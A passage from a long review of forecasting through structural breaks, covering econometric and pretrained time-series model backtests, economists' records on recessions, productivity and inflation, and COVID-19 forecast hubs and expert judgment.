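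Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, tested the simpler approach of leaving the crisis months out of the estimation, using forecasts made as the crisis unfolded. They made no other change to an older VAR of 11 US monthly and quarterly series. In the paper's July 2020 version, they found that estimating the coefficients on data up to 2019 gave more stable and reasonable forecasts than including the newest data. The outlook was "quite pessimistic" because falls in activity had lasted a long time in the pre-pandemic data, but output rebounded sharply in the third quarter of 2020. According to the version published in 2024, the model forecast poorly in the second quarter of 2020 and afterwards was about as accurate as the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular survey of US economists.

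Modelling a break in detail can make forecasts worse. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, estimated two models of monthly British output on data from 2019 and 2020, then forecast the next 18 months one month at a time. A plain autoregression fitted the lockdown data very badly but forecast well. Adding seven adjustments, three for single months and four for longer shifts, made the model reproduce the collapse closely but forecast very badly.

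The plain model succeeded partly by accident. Suppose a series stays near 50 for a year and then near 20 for a year. A model with a single average fits these data best by treating each value as nearly equal to the one before, which is true in every month except one. Its forecasts then barely depend on the average, so it behaves like a robust device. The detailed model removed the jumps but still assumed that output carried over from month to month as before. The researchers show that letting this carry-over change on the same dates as the average can improve forecasts markedly. They also mention overfitting and bad luck as possible reasons for the detailed model's failure.

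### Factor models in two crises

Factor models summarise many series by a few common movements, such as those in real activity, prices and financial conditions. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (Hiraki, Chib and Omori, 2026) compares several factor models with a large VAR on 20 US series. All the models allow volatility to change over time. The common factors partly carry over from one quarter to the next in the "dynamic" versions but not in the "static" ones. The table shows the percentage by which each factor model reduced squared error relative to the VAR when forecasting one quarter ahead. A minus sign means the factor model was worse.

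| Series | Factor model | Other quarters since 2000 | 2008–09 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Dynamic | 7 | −16 | −12 |
| Output growth | Static | −8 | −122 | 6 |
| Federal funds rate | Dynamic | −32 | 57 | 46 |
| Federal funds rate | Static | −48 | 49 | 58 |
| Share prices | Dynamic | 12 | 14 | −48 |
| Share prices | Static | 15 | 12 | −24 |

Both factor models forecast the federal funds rate, the central bank's main interest rate, much better than the VAR in the two crises but worse in calmer times. For output, the static model's squared error in 2008–09 was more than twice the VAR's, so a forecaster who relied on that experience would have rejected it. In the pandemic, however, it was the most accurate of the three models. Each crisis contributes only eight quarters, so one or two extreme quarters can determine the result.

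### Pretrained models in the pandemic

Pretrained time-series models learn from very large collections of data from many fields and can then forecast a new series without further training. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tested Amazon's Chronos, Nixtla's TimeGPT and Salesforce's Moirai on New Zealand's economy. Each model forecast annual growth one quarter ahead using only the past values of the series. The results for national output are below. The errors are scaled separately for each period, so they can be compared within a column but not across columns.

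| Method | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical model | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.71 |
| TimeGPT | 0.95 | 0.82 | 2.52 |
| Chronos (small version) | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Moirai (base version) | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Jetwiriyanon and colleagues conclude that pretrained models recover accuracy faster than classical ones after a shock, but only Moirai's results clearly support this for national output. In 2023–24, TimeGPT's average error was almost three times that of repeating the last value, and Chronos was also slightly worse than that baseline. The researchers describe forecasts that overshot after the shock and stayed biased for several quarters. With only 12 quarters in the pandemic period, even Moirai's large lead over the baseline narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

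Moirai's lead is also hard to interpret. Past growth figures contained no information about the coming lockdown, yet Moirai's average error in 2020–22 was about two-thirds lower than the baseline's. Some of this could be skill, because a collapse in one quarter makes annual growth look very high a year later, and a good model can anticipate that. But the researchers acknowledge that the test series may have been in the models' training data. Even if the New Zealand figures weren't, the developers released all three models after the lockdowns, so the models could have learned what a lockdown and a reopening look like from other countries' data. A fair backtest would need a model whose training data ended before 2020. The researchers also found Moirai about as good as the New Zealand central bank's own models, but that comparison ends in 2019.

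Training only on artificial series avoids leaked data. Sprangers and colleagues trained NHITS this way and tested it on real series from a forecasting competition. When they supplied only a few dozen past values, the pretrained network had 26% to 34% lower errors on daily, monthly and quarterly series than the same network trained from scratch. With full histories, it had higher errors. The gain on short histories could matter after a break, when forecasters who discard the old data have little left to use. But AutoETS was more accurate than either network on those histories. They also came from the ends of long-established series, which hadn't necessarily just been through a break.

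### Why a known break makes the task easier

Across these tests, methods that update quickly usually recover from a large location shift within a few observations, without any information about its cause. Whether they are the better choice depends on how common such shifts are. In the SynForecast test, AutoETS is less accurate than NHITS by 0.09 if there was no jump and more accurate by 1.15 if there was one six months earlier. If these are the only two possibilities, AutoETS is the better choice when the probability of the jump is above about 7%. The test can't be used to estimate that probability, because the researchers decided how many series would have a jump. Backtests have the same weakness when researchers select a period because it contains a crisis, since this favours methods that react quickly and leaves out the calm years in which they react to noise.

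Researchers also already know the outcome when they choose which methods to compare and recommend. A forecaster in 2008 would have had to choose between the corrected output model and the uncorrected unemployment model without knowing which average was about to change. The pandemic tests amount to little more than one case, although they cover Britain, the United States and New Zealand.

None of these tests measures whether a method can foresee a break. In the SynForecast data, the earlier values give no sign of a coming jump. All three methods therefore became much less accurate when the jump came after the first forecast, and no better method could have avoided this. The historical backtests gave the models past economic data, but no news of failing banks or a spreading virus. Most of these backtests also forecast only one period ahead, so the models received the first bad figure before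 making their next forecast.

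## The published record of economic forecasters

Economic forecasters publish their predictions before anyone knows the outcome, which avoids the main weakness of backtests. They use news and judgment as well as models. The largest collection of these forecasts covers recessions, which are turning points but not necessarily structural breaks. Forecasts of British productivity after 2008 and of inflation in 2021–2023 cover two slower changes, in which forecasters had to decide whether an old average still applied.

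### Recessions in 63 countries

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, collected forecasts of annual growth for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The private forecasts came from Consensus Economics, a London firm that averages the predictions of many economists every month. The official ones came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes forecasts each April and October. An and colleagues count any year in which output fell as a recession, which gives 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12%. A forecast missed a recession if it predicted growth. The private record looks like this:

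| Date of forecast | Recessions missed (of 153) | False calls (in 1,153 other years) | Share of recession calls that came true | Average over-prediction of growth in recessions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 | 38% | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 | 44% | 4.8 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 27 | 76% | 2.0 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 33 | 78% | 0.4 |

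Forecasters very rarely predicted recessions early, but their early predictions were somewhat informative. Five of the 13 recessions predicted in April of the year before the forecast year occurred, a success rate more than three times the base rate. In many of the false predictions made later, forecasters expected output to fall slightly and it rose slightly.

Forecasters missed all 70 recessions before the 2008 crisis, so the five early successes all came among the 83 later recessions. Some of those were also easier to predict. Greek output, for example, fell every year from 2008 to 2013, so after the first year or two a forecaster could predict another fall without foreseeing a turning point. The 153 recessions also provide fewer than 153 separate tests, because 40 of them happened in 2009.

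The IMF's forecasts missed 147 recessions when made in April of the year before and 40 when made in October of the recession year. Its errors correlated at more than 0.9 with those of private forecasters, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

Forecasters missed booms too. An and colleagues define a boom as a year in which growth is more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Even in December of a boom year, the average forecast of that year's growth was about 1.5 percentage points too low.

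### Information, incentives and slow revision

Forecasters may lack the information to predict recessions, because data arrive late, models can't produce large swings or the causes are unpredictable. An and colleagues tested the last explanation by leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis. The results were very similar, so surprise crises of these kinds don't explain the record.

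Incentives are another possible reason. A false alarm may damage a forecaster's reputation more than a correct warning improves it. An and colleagues think this explanation is less likely because forecasters also miss booms, and fear of a false alarm about a recession gives nobody a reason to underestimate a boom. But forecasters who want to stay close to their peers' forecasts have a reason to underestimate both booms and recessions.

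The third explanation is that forecasters take too long to respond to new information, a habit the economist William Nordhaus described in 1987 as breaking the news to ourselves slowly. If a forecast made full use of the available information, its last revision would not help predict its next one. An and colleagues found that one revision did help predict the next. When private forecasters cut a growth forecast by one point between October and April, they typically cut it by about another 0.35 points by the following October. For the IMF, the figure was 0.21.

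In recession years, however, the figure for private forecasters was only about 0.09, which is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Forecasters revised much faster in those years but started from forecasts that were much too high. They cut most of their forecasts several times in a row, but this doesn't prove they were slow, because years selected for ending badly will have mostly downward revisions even if each forecast was reasonable when it was made.

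### The 2008 crisis as forecasters saw it

In October 2007, two months before the US economy peaked, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York forecast growth of 2.6% for 2008. Forecast errors from 1986 to 2006 implied a 70% chance of growth between 1.3% and 3.9%. Output fell by 3.3%, according to the bank's post-mortem, *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter 2011). The staff's April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was 4.4 percentage points too low, a difference of more than six million people. Past errors implied a 70% chance that the forecast would be within 0.7 points.

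Some of the error in growth forecasts is due to revised data. The first estimates for 2008 showed only a mild fall in output, and the figure reached 3.3% only after three years of revisions. Unemployment figures hardly change after publication, so they better measure how badly the forecasts failed.

Potter describes three mistakes. The staff found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued, so they gave little weight to the possibility of a large fall in prices. They did not analyse the new kinds of mortgage finance closely enough, partly because they assumed that markets were efficient. Although they understood the risk of a financial crisis from mid-2007, they did not fully connect it to output and jobs until 2008. In a later speech, *Models only get you so far*, Potter refers to "numerous signals" available before the crisis. So at least some of the information had reached the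 forecasters, but they had no model that turned it into a forecast of a deep recession.

Potter considers complacency after the Great Moderation the biggest failure. In *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, Ng and Tambalotti (2012) also point to those calm decades and try to measure how much the calm made the recession look nearly impossible.

Private economists did no better. In the third quarter of 2008, more than six months into the recession, respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters expected, on average, that growth would slow at the end of the year and pick up in early 2009.

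### Judgment against models

Wieland and Wolters (2010), in *The Diversity of Forecasts from Macroeconomic Models of the U.S. Economy*, re-estimated six models every quarter, using only the data available at that date. One was a vector autoregression. The other five were based on theories of how households, firms and the central bank behave, and the two largest were of the kind that central banks use. Although they chose the models in hindsight, none of the models indicated a downturn in the third quarter of 2008.

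Their comparison for two recessions is below. The figures are typical errors, in percentage points of annualised growth, with large misses weighted more heavily.

| Quarters ahead | Professionals, 2007–09 | Average of six models, 2007–09 | Professionals, 2000–02 | Average of six models, 2000–02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current quarter) | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 3.30 | 4.69 | 2.30 | 2.25 |
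| 2 | 4.11 | 4.94 | 2.21 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 4.80 | 5.29 | 2.65 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 5.39 | 5.62 | 2.13 | 2.19 |

In 2007–09, professional forecasters' error was half that of the models for the current quarter, but only 4% smaller for forecasts a year ahead. Their advantage came mainly from recent news. They cut their forecasts sharply after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, while the models still had only the previous quarter's figures. In the milder recession of 2001, the professionals had almost no advantage at any horizon, although they were ahead at every horizon around the recession of 1990–91.

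The models did better in the recovery, and from the second quarter of 2009 several predicted the upturn about as well as the professionals. When Wieland and Wolters started the models from the professionals' estimate of the current quarter, some forecast the recovery well one quarter earlier. This suggests using judgment to estimate the current state of the economy and a model to project it forward, although the 2009 evidence covers only a few quarters.

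Federal Reserve policymakers failed to anticipate the recession, underestimated its depth and then consistently over-predicted the speed of the recovery, according to research by the economists Lansing and Pyle, summarised in FA Magazine. The New York Fed's own theory-based model predicted growth considerably better than the policymakers' median forecast and about as well as private forecasters, according to *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. So models that return to an old average don't always over-predict after a slump, and people without such a model can make the same mistake.

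### British productivity

Forecasters of British productivity had much more time to notice that the trend had changed. The OBR assumed in 16 successive forecasts that productivity growth would recover to its pre-crisis rate, according to City A.M.'s *Budget 2017* (2017). After a decade of slower growth following the crisis, output per hour was about 15% lower than it would have been at the old rate.

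The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2017) describes a series of explanations for weak productivity, each of which gave the OBR reason to expect a recovery. At first, firms seemed to be keeping workers they didn't need until demand returned. This explanation became less plausible once firms started hiring again. Damaged banks then seemed to be slowing the movement of money and workers to more productive firms, but productivity stayed weak after the banks recovered. Later, the OBR expected low unemployment to push up wages and encourage firms to use labour more efficiently, but this hadn't happened by 2017. Productivity grew by 1.5% in 2016 but weakened again the next year.

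By 2017, there was strong evidence of a lasting slowdown in productivity growth. On the OBR's figures, productivity had grown by 2.1% a year before the crisis, but by 0.2% a year over the five years to 2017. Suppose that growth in a single year typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points, and that each year is independent. A five-year average of 0.2% would then be about 50 times as likely if the true average were 0.5% as if it were still 2.1%. A forecaster who initially gave a lasting slowdown a 10% chance should by then have raised it to about 85%.

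But the calculation leaves out the possibility the OBR believed in, a slump that lasts many years and then ends. The growth data alone could not rule that out, so the OBR had to rely on its explanations, and it could have lowered its forecasts each time an explanation failed.

In November 2017, the OBR cut its forecast of trend productivity growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year. It still expected growth to rise to 1.2% by 2022, and assumed 2.0% from 2030–31 in its long-term projections the following year. The November 2025 forecast is much lower but also rises, from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*). The IMF, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the US Congressional Budget Office made similar mistakes and had to lower their productivity forecasts in the same period.

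Forecasts of total output were less affected, because employment and working hours grew faster than the OBR expected. According to the OBR's 2025 evaluation of its record since 2010, quoted by the news service MNI, it predicted too little growth one year ahead, by 0.4 points on average, and too much at longer horizons. Outside forecasters of the British economy made the same pattern of errors. A wrong assumption about long-run average growth could explain the errors at longer horizons.

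### The inflation of 2021–2023

Inflation moved much faster. In Britain it reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. Central banks elsewhere were similarly surprised. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared six of them in a review that the Bank commissioned from the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. These are the typical errors, in percentage points, of their inflation forecasts one year ahead:

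| Central bank | 2015–2019 | 2020 to early 2021 | Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |

Central banks' forecasting accuracy before the inflation surge did not predict their accuracy during it. Sweden's central bank had the smallest errors in 2015–2019 and the largest from mid-2021, while Norway's central bank moved from the largest errors to the second smallest. The countries faced different shocks, so the rankings don't necessarily reflect skill.

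Private forecasters' one-year-ahead errors for British inflation were almost exactly as large as the Bank of England's, with a correlation of 0.97. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) also compares its forecasts with two statistical models, a mechanical version of its own theory-based model, and a survey of outside economists, none of which would have done better over the past decade. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reports a formal test in which the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks. Although no readily available alternative was better, an error of more than 4 percentage points was still just as serious for someone who relied on the forecast.

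Much of the surge was probably unforeseeable. The Bank made its mid-2021 forecasts before Russia invaded Ukraine. Its staff later recalculated them using the actual path of energy prices, which removed about half of the error at the peak. Other global factors explained most of the rest.

The Bank had less excuse for its inflation and wage forecasts after 2022, which were repeatedly too low even though the shocks had already happened. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) describes the same problem in its own forecasts. The direct effect of energy prices was about what the OBR had expected, but workers were scarce and won larger pay rises than expected, which kept inflation high. Economics Observatory, a site where economists discuss policy, suggests that the Bank relied too much on people continuing to expect low inflation. Bernanke criticises the Bank for making each forecast by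 slightly adjusting the previous one, which can hide a change in how the economy works.

Unlike productivity, inflation did return much of the way to its expected level. Someone who repeated the latest figure during the surge would have predicted 11.1% indefinitely. In November 2025, the OBR put inflation for that year at 3.5%. A forecast of 2%, the Bank's target, would have been 1.5 points too low, while a forecast of 11.1% would have been 7.6 points too high. The Bank correctly expected a large fall in inflation but misjudged how quickly and completely it would happen.

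Energy prices rose sharply again in 2026 as conflict in the Middle East escalated, a few days before the OBR published its March forecast and too late for the forecast to include the rise. The OBR has since adjusted its assumption about how much energy prices affect other prices. That should help if workers respond as they did in 2022, but their response then depended on a shortage of labour.

### Recessions that didn't come

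Forecasters sometimes predict a downturn that doesn't happen. In late 2022, after central banks had raised interest rates quickly to reduce inflation, many economists expected a US recession in 2023, but the economy kept growing. In November 2022, the Bank of England forecast a mild but long recession in Britain. Bernanke notes that this recession did not occur either, and he attributes the error partly to assumptions the Bank's forecasters had to take from outside. For example, they assume that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, even if the Bank's policymakers disagree.

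These errors differ from the pattern in the 63 countries, where forecasters almost never predicted a recession too early. Forecasters seem more willing to risk that mistake when a familiar cause, such as a rapid rise in interest rates, is already visible. The US case is still only one miss, and economists who put the chance of a recession at 65% should expect to see no recession in about one such year in three.

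### Would a 15% chance excuse the forecast?

Forecasters accused of missing a recession often answer that it had only a small chance, such as 15%, and so didn't belong in the central forecast. That is a good answer to criticism based only on the number of recessions missed. In the data from 63 countries, someone who knew only the base rate of 12% would have predicted growth every year, missing all 153 recessions but never wrongly predicting one. Consensus forecasts made in April of the year before had much the same record.

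But the answer works only if the forecaster really thought the chance was 15%. The New York Fed's staff thought the risks were mainly on the downside, but until autumn 2008 they gave a recession as deep as the actual one no more than a 15% chance, which could mean 14% or 1%. Once the recession happened, a forecast of 15% would have had a Brier score of 0.72, and a forecast of 1% would have had a score of 0.98. The recession is also evidence for the first forecast over the second, with a likelihood ratio of 15 to 1.

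The range based on past errors was inconsistent with a 15% chance of such a deep recession. A symmetrical 70% range leaves 15% of the probability below its lower end. The range for 2008 started at 1.3%, but it would have had to start at −3.3% to give growth that low or lower a 15% chance. If errors had followed a normal distribution, the range would have implied a chance of less than one in 500,000 that growth would be −3.3% or worse. Potter rightly calls assuming a normal distribution a mistake, but the deeper problem was that the range came from two decades without a severe recession.

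When the economist Robert Barro saw the staff's calculations, he pointed out that US share prices had fallen about as far as they had in countries that suffered depressions. Taking this into account raised the estimated chance of a recession as deep as the actual one to about 50%. The staff's 15% estimate therefore depended partly on which past cases they had considered comparable.

Forecast ranges can also be too wide: Wolters tested theory-based models over a longer period and found that they overestimated the uncertainty around their forecasts. Measuring calibration requires a long record of stated probabilities, but most economic forecasters have published only a single number or a range based on past errors.

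The excuse also weakens as a recession approaches, because forecasters who gave it a 15% chance a year ahead should have raised that figure as bad news arrived. Yet in April of the recession year, the consensus forecast still missed 69 of the 153 recessions, and professional forecasters still expected growth in the third quarter of 2008.

An unlikely outcome can influence decisions without becoming the central forecast. In 2009, US regulators tested whether large banks had enough capital to survive a longer and deeper recession than most forecasters expected. Bernanke recommends that the Bank of England publish alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast. But scenarios cover only the risks their authors think of. In July 2020, the OBR published three scenarios for the economy after COVID-19, and none included the inflation that followed.

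## Epidemic forecasts during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best-documented case of forecasting through abrupt change. Epidemic modellers submitted forecasts every week in a standard format, before anyone knew the outcome, so researchers could score dozens of teams on the same targets and against the same baseline. Unlike most economic forecasters, the modellers published ranges as well as single numbers. Several waves and new variants arrived within two years, so forecasters faced the same kind of test repeatedly.

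### How a forecast hub works

A forecast hub collects predictions of the same quantities, in the same format, from independent teams. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set one up in April 2020 with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Universities, companies and individuals submitted weekly forecasts of reported deaths, and added cases in July 2020. Most forecasts covered the next one to four weeks. For cases, each team gave a median and the ends of its 50%, 80% and 95% ranges. The hub's staff formed an ensemble by taking the median of the teams' values at each of these points, and the CDC published it.

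The hub also ran a baseline that predicts the latest weekly count will continue. The widths of its prediction ranges are based on past week-to-week changes in the count.

The main score, called the weighted interval score, is lower, and therefore better, when a forecast's ranges are narrow and contain the outcome. For a single 95% range, the score is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Suppose one team predicts 900 to 1,100 cases, another predicts 700 to 1,300, and 1,200 occur. The first team scores 200 plus 40 times 100, or 4,200, and the second scores 600. If 1,000 cases had occurred, the first team would have scored 200 and the second still 600. The full score combines several ranges with the error of the median. Evaluators divide it by the baseline's score, so a figure below 1 means the forecast was better than the baseline.

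### Cases in the United States

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts from August 2020 to December 2021. At the state level, only 7 of 22 teams scored better than the baseline. Most teams were overconfident. No team's 50% ranges contained more than 36% of outcomes, and one team's 95% ranges contained as few as 23%.

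The ranges missed the actual counts most often when cases were growing. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's one-week-ahead 95% ranges contained the actual counts for fewer than half of the states. Coverage also fell below 50% as the Delta and Omicron variants spread. In the last set of case forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, the actual counts fell outside the 95% range in most places at every horizon.

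Teams generally predicted too few cases while numbers rose and too many while they fell. Their confident predictions of an increase were most often for a week that turned out to be the peak. The baseline always predicts a flat line, yet it scored better than most teams during rises and falls because its ranges were wider. Wider ranges would therefore have improved many teams' scores without helping a hospital judge whether to expect more patients.

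### Why deaths were easier

Death forecasts were much better. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, and 18 scored better than the baseline. The ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's, and its 95% ranges contained 90% of outcomes. Deaths lag cases, so forecasters could use current cases to predict later deaths. The usual health data contained no similar early sign of a rise in cases.

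The American comparison is a little unfair to the case forecasts, because the evaluation of deaths ended in October 2021, before Omicron. A European hub provides a cleaner one, with cases and deaths in 32 countries over the same year from March 2021. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, report the typical score of its ensemble relative to the baseline:

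| Forecast | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Deaths | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The case ensemble had lost most of its advantage at four weeks ahead. Sherratt and colleagues point out that one COVID-19 infection typically leads to the next in less than a week. A four-week forecast therefore covers several rounds of infection, and any change in how fast the virus spreads compounds with each round.

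Like case forecasts, death forecasts were too low as numbers rose and too high as they fell. In some waves, such as those Cramer and colleagues examined in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained less than 80% of outcomes.

### A new variant in Germany and Poland

A more infectious variant can spread unnoticed while total cases are falling. In this invented example, cases of the old variant fall by 20% a week, while those of the new one double:

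| Week | Old variant | New variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |
| 1 | 800 | 40 | 840 |
| 2 | 640 | 80 | 720 |
| 3 | 512 | 160 | 672 |
| 4 | 410 | 320 | 730 |
| 5 | 328 | 640 | 968 |

In week 2, the total has just fallen by 14%. A forecaster who extends that trend predicts about 450 cases for week 5, less than half the actual number. Someone who knows each variant's count and growth rate can predict the rebound exactly.

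Something similar happened in early 2021, when the Alpha variant replaced the original virus. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022), in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, evaluated 15 models from January to April, following a plan registered in advance so they couldn't choose favourable results afterwards. German health authorities reported in February that Alpha's share was growing, but warned that their samples might not be representative. Only two teams forecasting for Germany added the variant to their models, both on 1 March, after total case numbers had started to rise. One of them went from the lowest forecasts of any team to the highest.

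Only one model predicted the German rebound on 15 February. It extended recent trends county by county, and cases had already begun to rise in a few states. But earlier in the decline it had also predicted upturns that didn't happen, so its success is weak evidence of skill.

Two models built by Polish teams predicted the peak in Poland in early April, when most others predicted further growth. The teams had expected the government to tighten restrictions, as it did on 27 March, and thought that spring weather might help. This suggests that local knowledge can improve forecasts of a turning point, although the evidence comes from only one peak.

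Bracher and colleagues also pooled these results with those from an earlier study period in autumn 2020. Over both periods, the case ensemble was no better than the baseline three and four weeks ahead. At four weeks, its 95% ranges contained 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland.

### Ensembles

Ensembles nevertheless performed most consistently. In the American death forecasts, the ensemble was the only model to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time, even though it ranked first less often than any other. In Europe, it scored better than 83% of the individual models' results for cases and 91% for deaths.

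Taking the median of the models protected the ensemble from extreme forecasts. When Sherratt and colleagues recalculated the European death forecasts for one week ahead, the median scored 0.61 relative to the baseline (lower is better), while a few extreme forecasts raised the mean's score to 1.81, worse than the baseline.

Organisers of a hub also need to know how many models to recruit and whether to favour the best ones. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, recombined the European models for five countries into ensembles of every available size. Accuracy improved most as ensembles grew from two to four models, then levelled off or improved more slowly. They also tried using only the models with the best scores over the previous four weeks, with and without extra weight for the most accurate. Neither approach was consistently better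 than the plain median of all models. The researchers suggest that a model's past accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it will do when conditions keep changing.

More surprisingly, ensembles that mixed different types of model did no better than ensembles of a single type, although the single-type samples were small. Becker and colleagues recommend collecting about four to six models and taking their unweighted median. Their data included no near-identical or consistently terrible models, so this advice may not apply to a pool that contains either.

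A median ensemble can't predict a rise unless at least half of its models do, so it will be late at a turning point if most of them are. The median discounts a lone outlying forecast whether it is correct or absurd. In Poland, the two models that predicted the peak could barely move the median, because most of the others predicted growth.

### Forecasts several months ahead

Some teams forecast deaths up to 20 weeks ahead. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) compared 490,210 forecasts from 61 models, made between April 2020 and March 2021. Accuracy worsened by about 8% for each extra week ahead.

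For forecasts up to about four or five weeks ahead, models that fitted patterns in the data did better than most models of how infection spreads, but the infection models did better at longer horizons. Infection models whose builders reset them to match the latest data before each forecast did best at both short and long horizons. This resetting is similar to an intercept correction in economics. However, only 9% of the modelling groups did it, and they may also have been more careful in other ways.

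Rahmandad and colleagues then built a simple model in which people reduce contact as recent deaths rise and increase it again as deaths fall. For forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead, it was about as accurate as the best models in the American hub. However, they designed it with hindsight, and their comparison stops before the Delta variant and the main effects of mass vaccination.

### Experts and the public in early 2020

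Before the models had enough data, officials and journalists relied on expert judgment. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021) asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to make predictions about the rest of the year. The experts were mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists recruited through social media. Participants gave a best guess and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

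| Question | Median expert | Median layperson | Outcome | Experts' ranges containing it | Laypeople's ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by end of 2020 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections by end of 2020 | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

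The outcomes in the last three rows are themselves estimates. Experts were more accurate than the public on every question, even when the researchers compared them with only the most numerate quarter of the public. But well-calibrated experts would have had about 75% in every row. The experts' estimate of how deadly the virus was in Britain was fairly close. They were further off on how many people would catch it, which depended on what the government and the public did over the next eight months.

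For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed an American panel of 41 infectious disease modellers in 13 rounds from February to May 2020. In the first four rounds, the panel's median forecast of cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. From the fifth round on, after the experts began receiving feedback on their earlier forecasts, the average error was 2.5%.

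The panel's combined 90% ranges contained the outcome all 13 times. This doesn't prove that they were too wide, because well-calibrated ranges would contain all 13 outcomes about a quarter of the time. The ranges also weren't especially wide in the worst weeks. According to Recchia and colleagues, the panel's 80% range in mid-March for the following Sunday ended at 24,180 cases, but the count reached 33,404.

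The way McAndrew and Reich combined the answers probably helped. If one expert expects 100 to 200 cases and another expects 300 to 400, averaging their probabilities gives a range of about 100 to 400, which covers both forecasts. Averaging the ends of their ranges, which is closer to what the hubs did, gives 200 to 300, a range that both experts thought unlikely.

In mid-March, when the United States had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, the panel put the chance of more than 250,000 deaths by the end of the year at almost one in two. About 337,000 people died. A model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

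### Crowds and experts against models

Once the models had data, people and models performed about equally well. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, ran a public tournament for 13 weeks in the summer of 2021. Ninety people took part, including 21 self-described experts, and most submitted only one forecast. For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd's combined error was 5% higher than the European hub's by the usual score. It was 9% lower when the researchers scored errors in proportion to the number of cases.

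The two scores give different results because the usual one gives most weight to the weeks with the most cases. The crowd tended to predict higher numbers than the hub, which helped while cases were rising and hurt after they peaked in July. Both badly overshot that peak. Participants could also consult published models, so the contest wasn't strictly between people and models.

In the same tournament, death forecasts probably suffered because the ratio of deaths to cases was changing. Participants could choose to forecast how fast the virus was spreading, and a program then calculated cases and deaths. It calculated deaths from cases using a fixed ratio that participants couldn't adjust, while vaccination and a shift towards younger patients were probably changing the real one. The resulting death forecasts had about twice the error of the hub's, although the same people's case forecasts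 were competitive. After cases peaked, the crowd and the hub both predicted that deaths would fall too, but deaths kept rising into September.

Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, also compared experts with two mathematical models, during an epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Between November 2019 and March 2020, they asked 15 experts for the probability that cases in each local health zone would pass certain thresholds in the coming month. The experts' average forecast had about the same Brier score overall as the models, and no single expert did better than the average forecast. As a group, experts overestimated the chance of small outbreaks of at least two cases and underestimated the chance of large ones. In January, they gave the zone of Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases, and it had 22. The study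 covers only the end of the epidemic, when most zones had no cases, so it provides little evidence about forecasting a growing one.

### When people respond to the forecast

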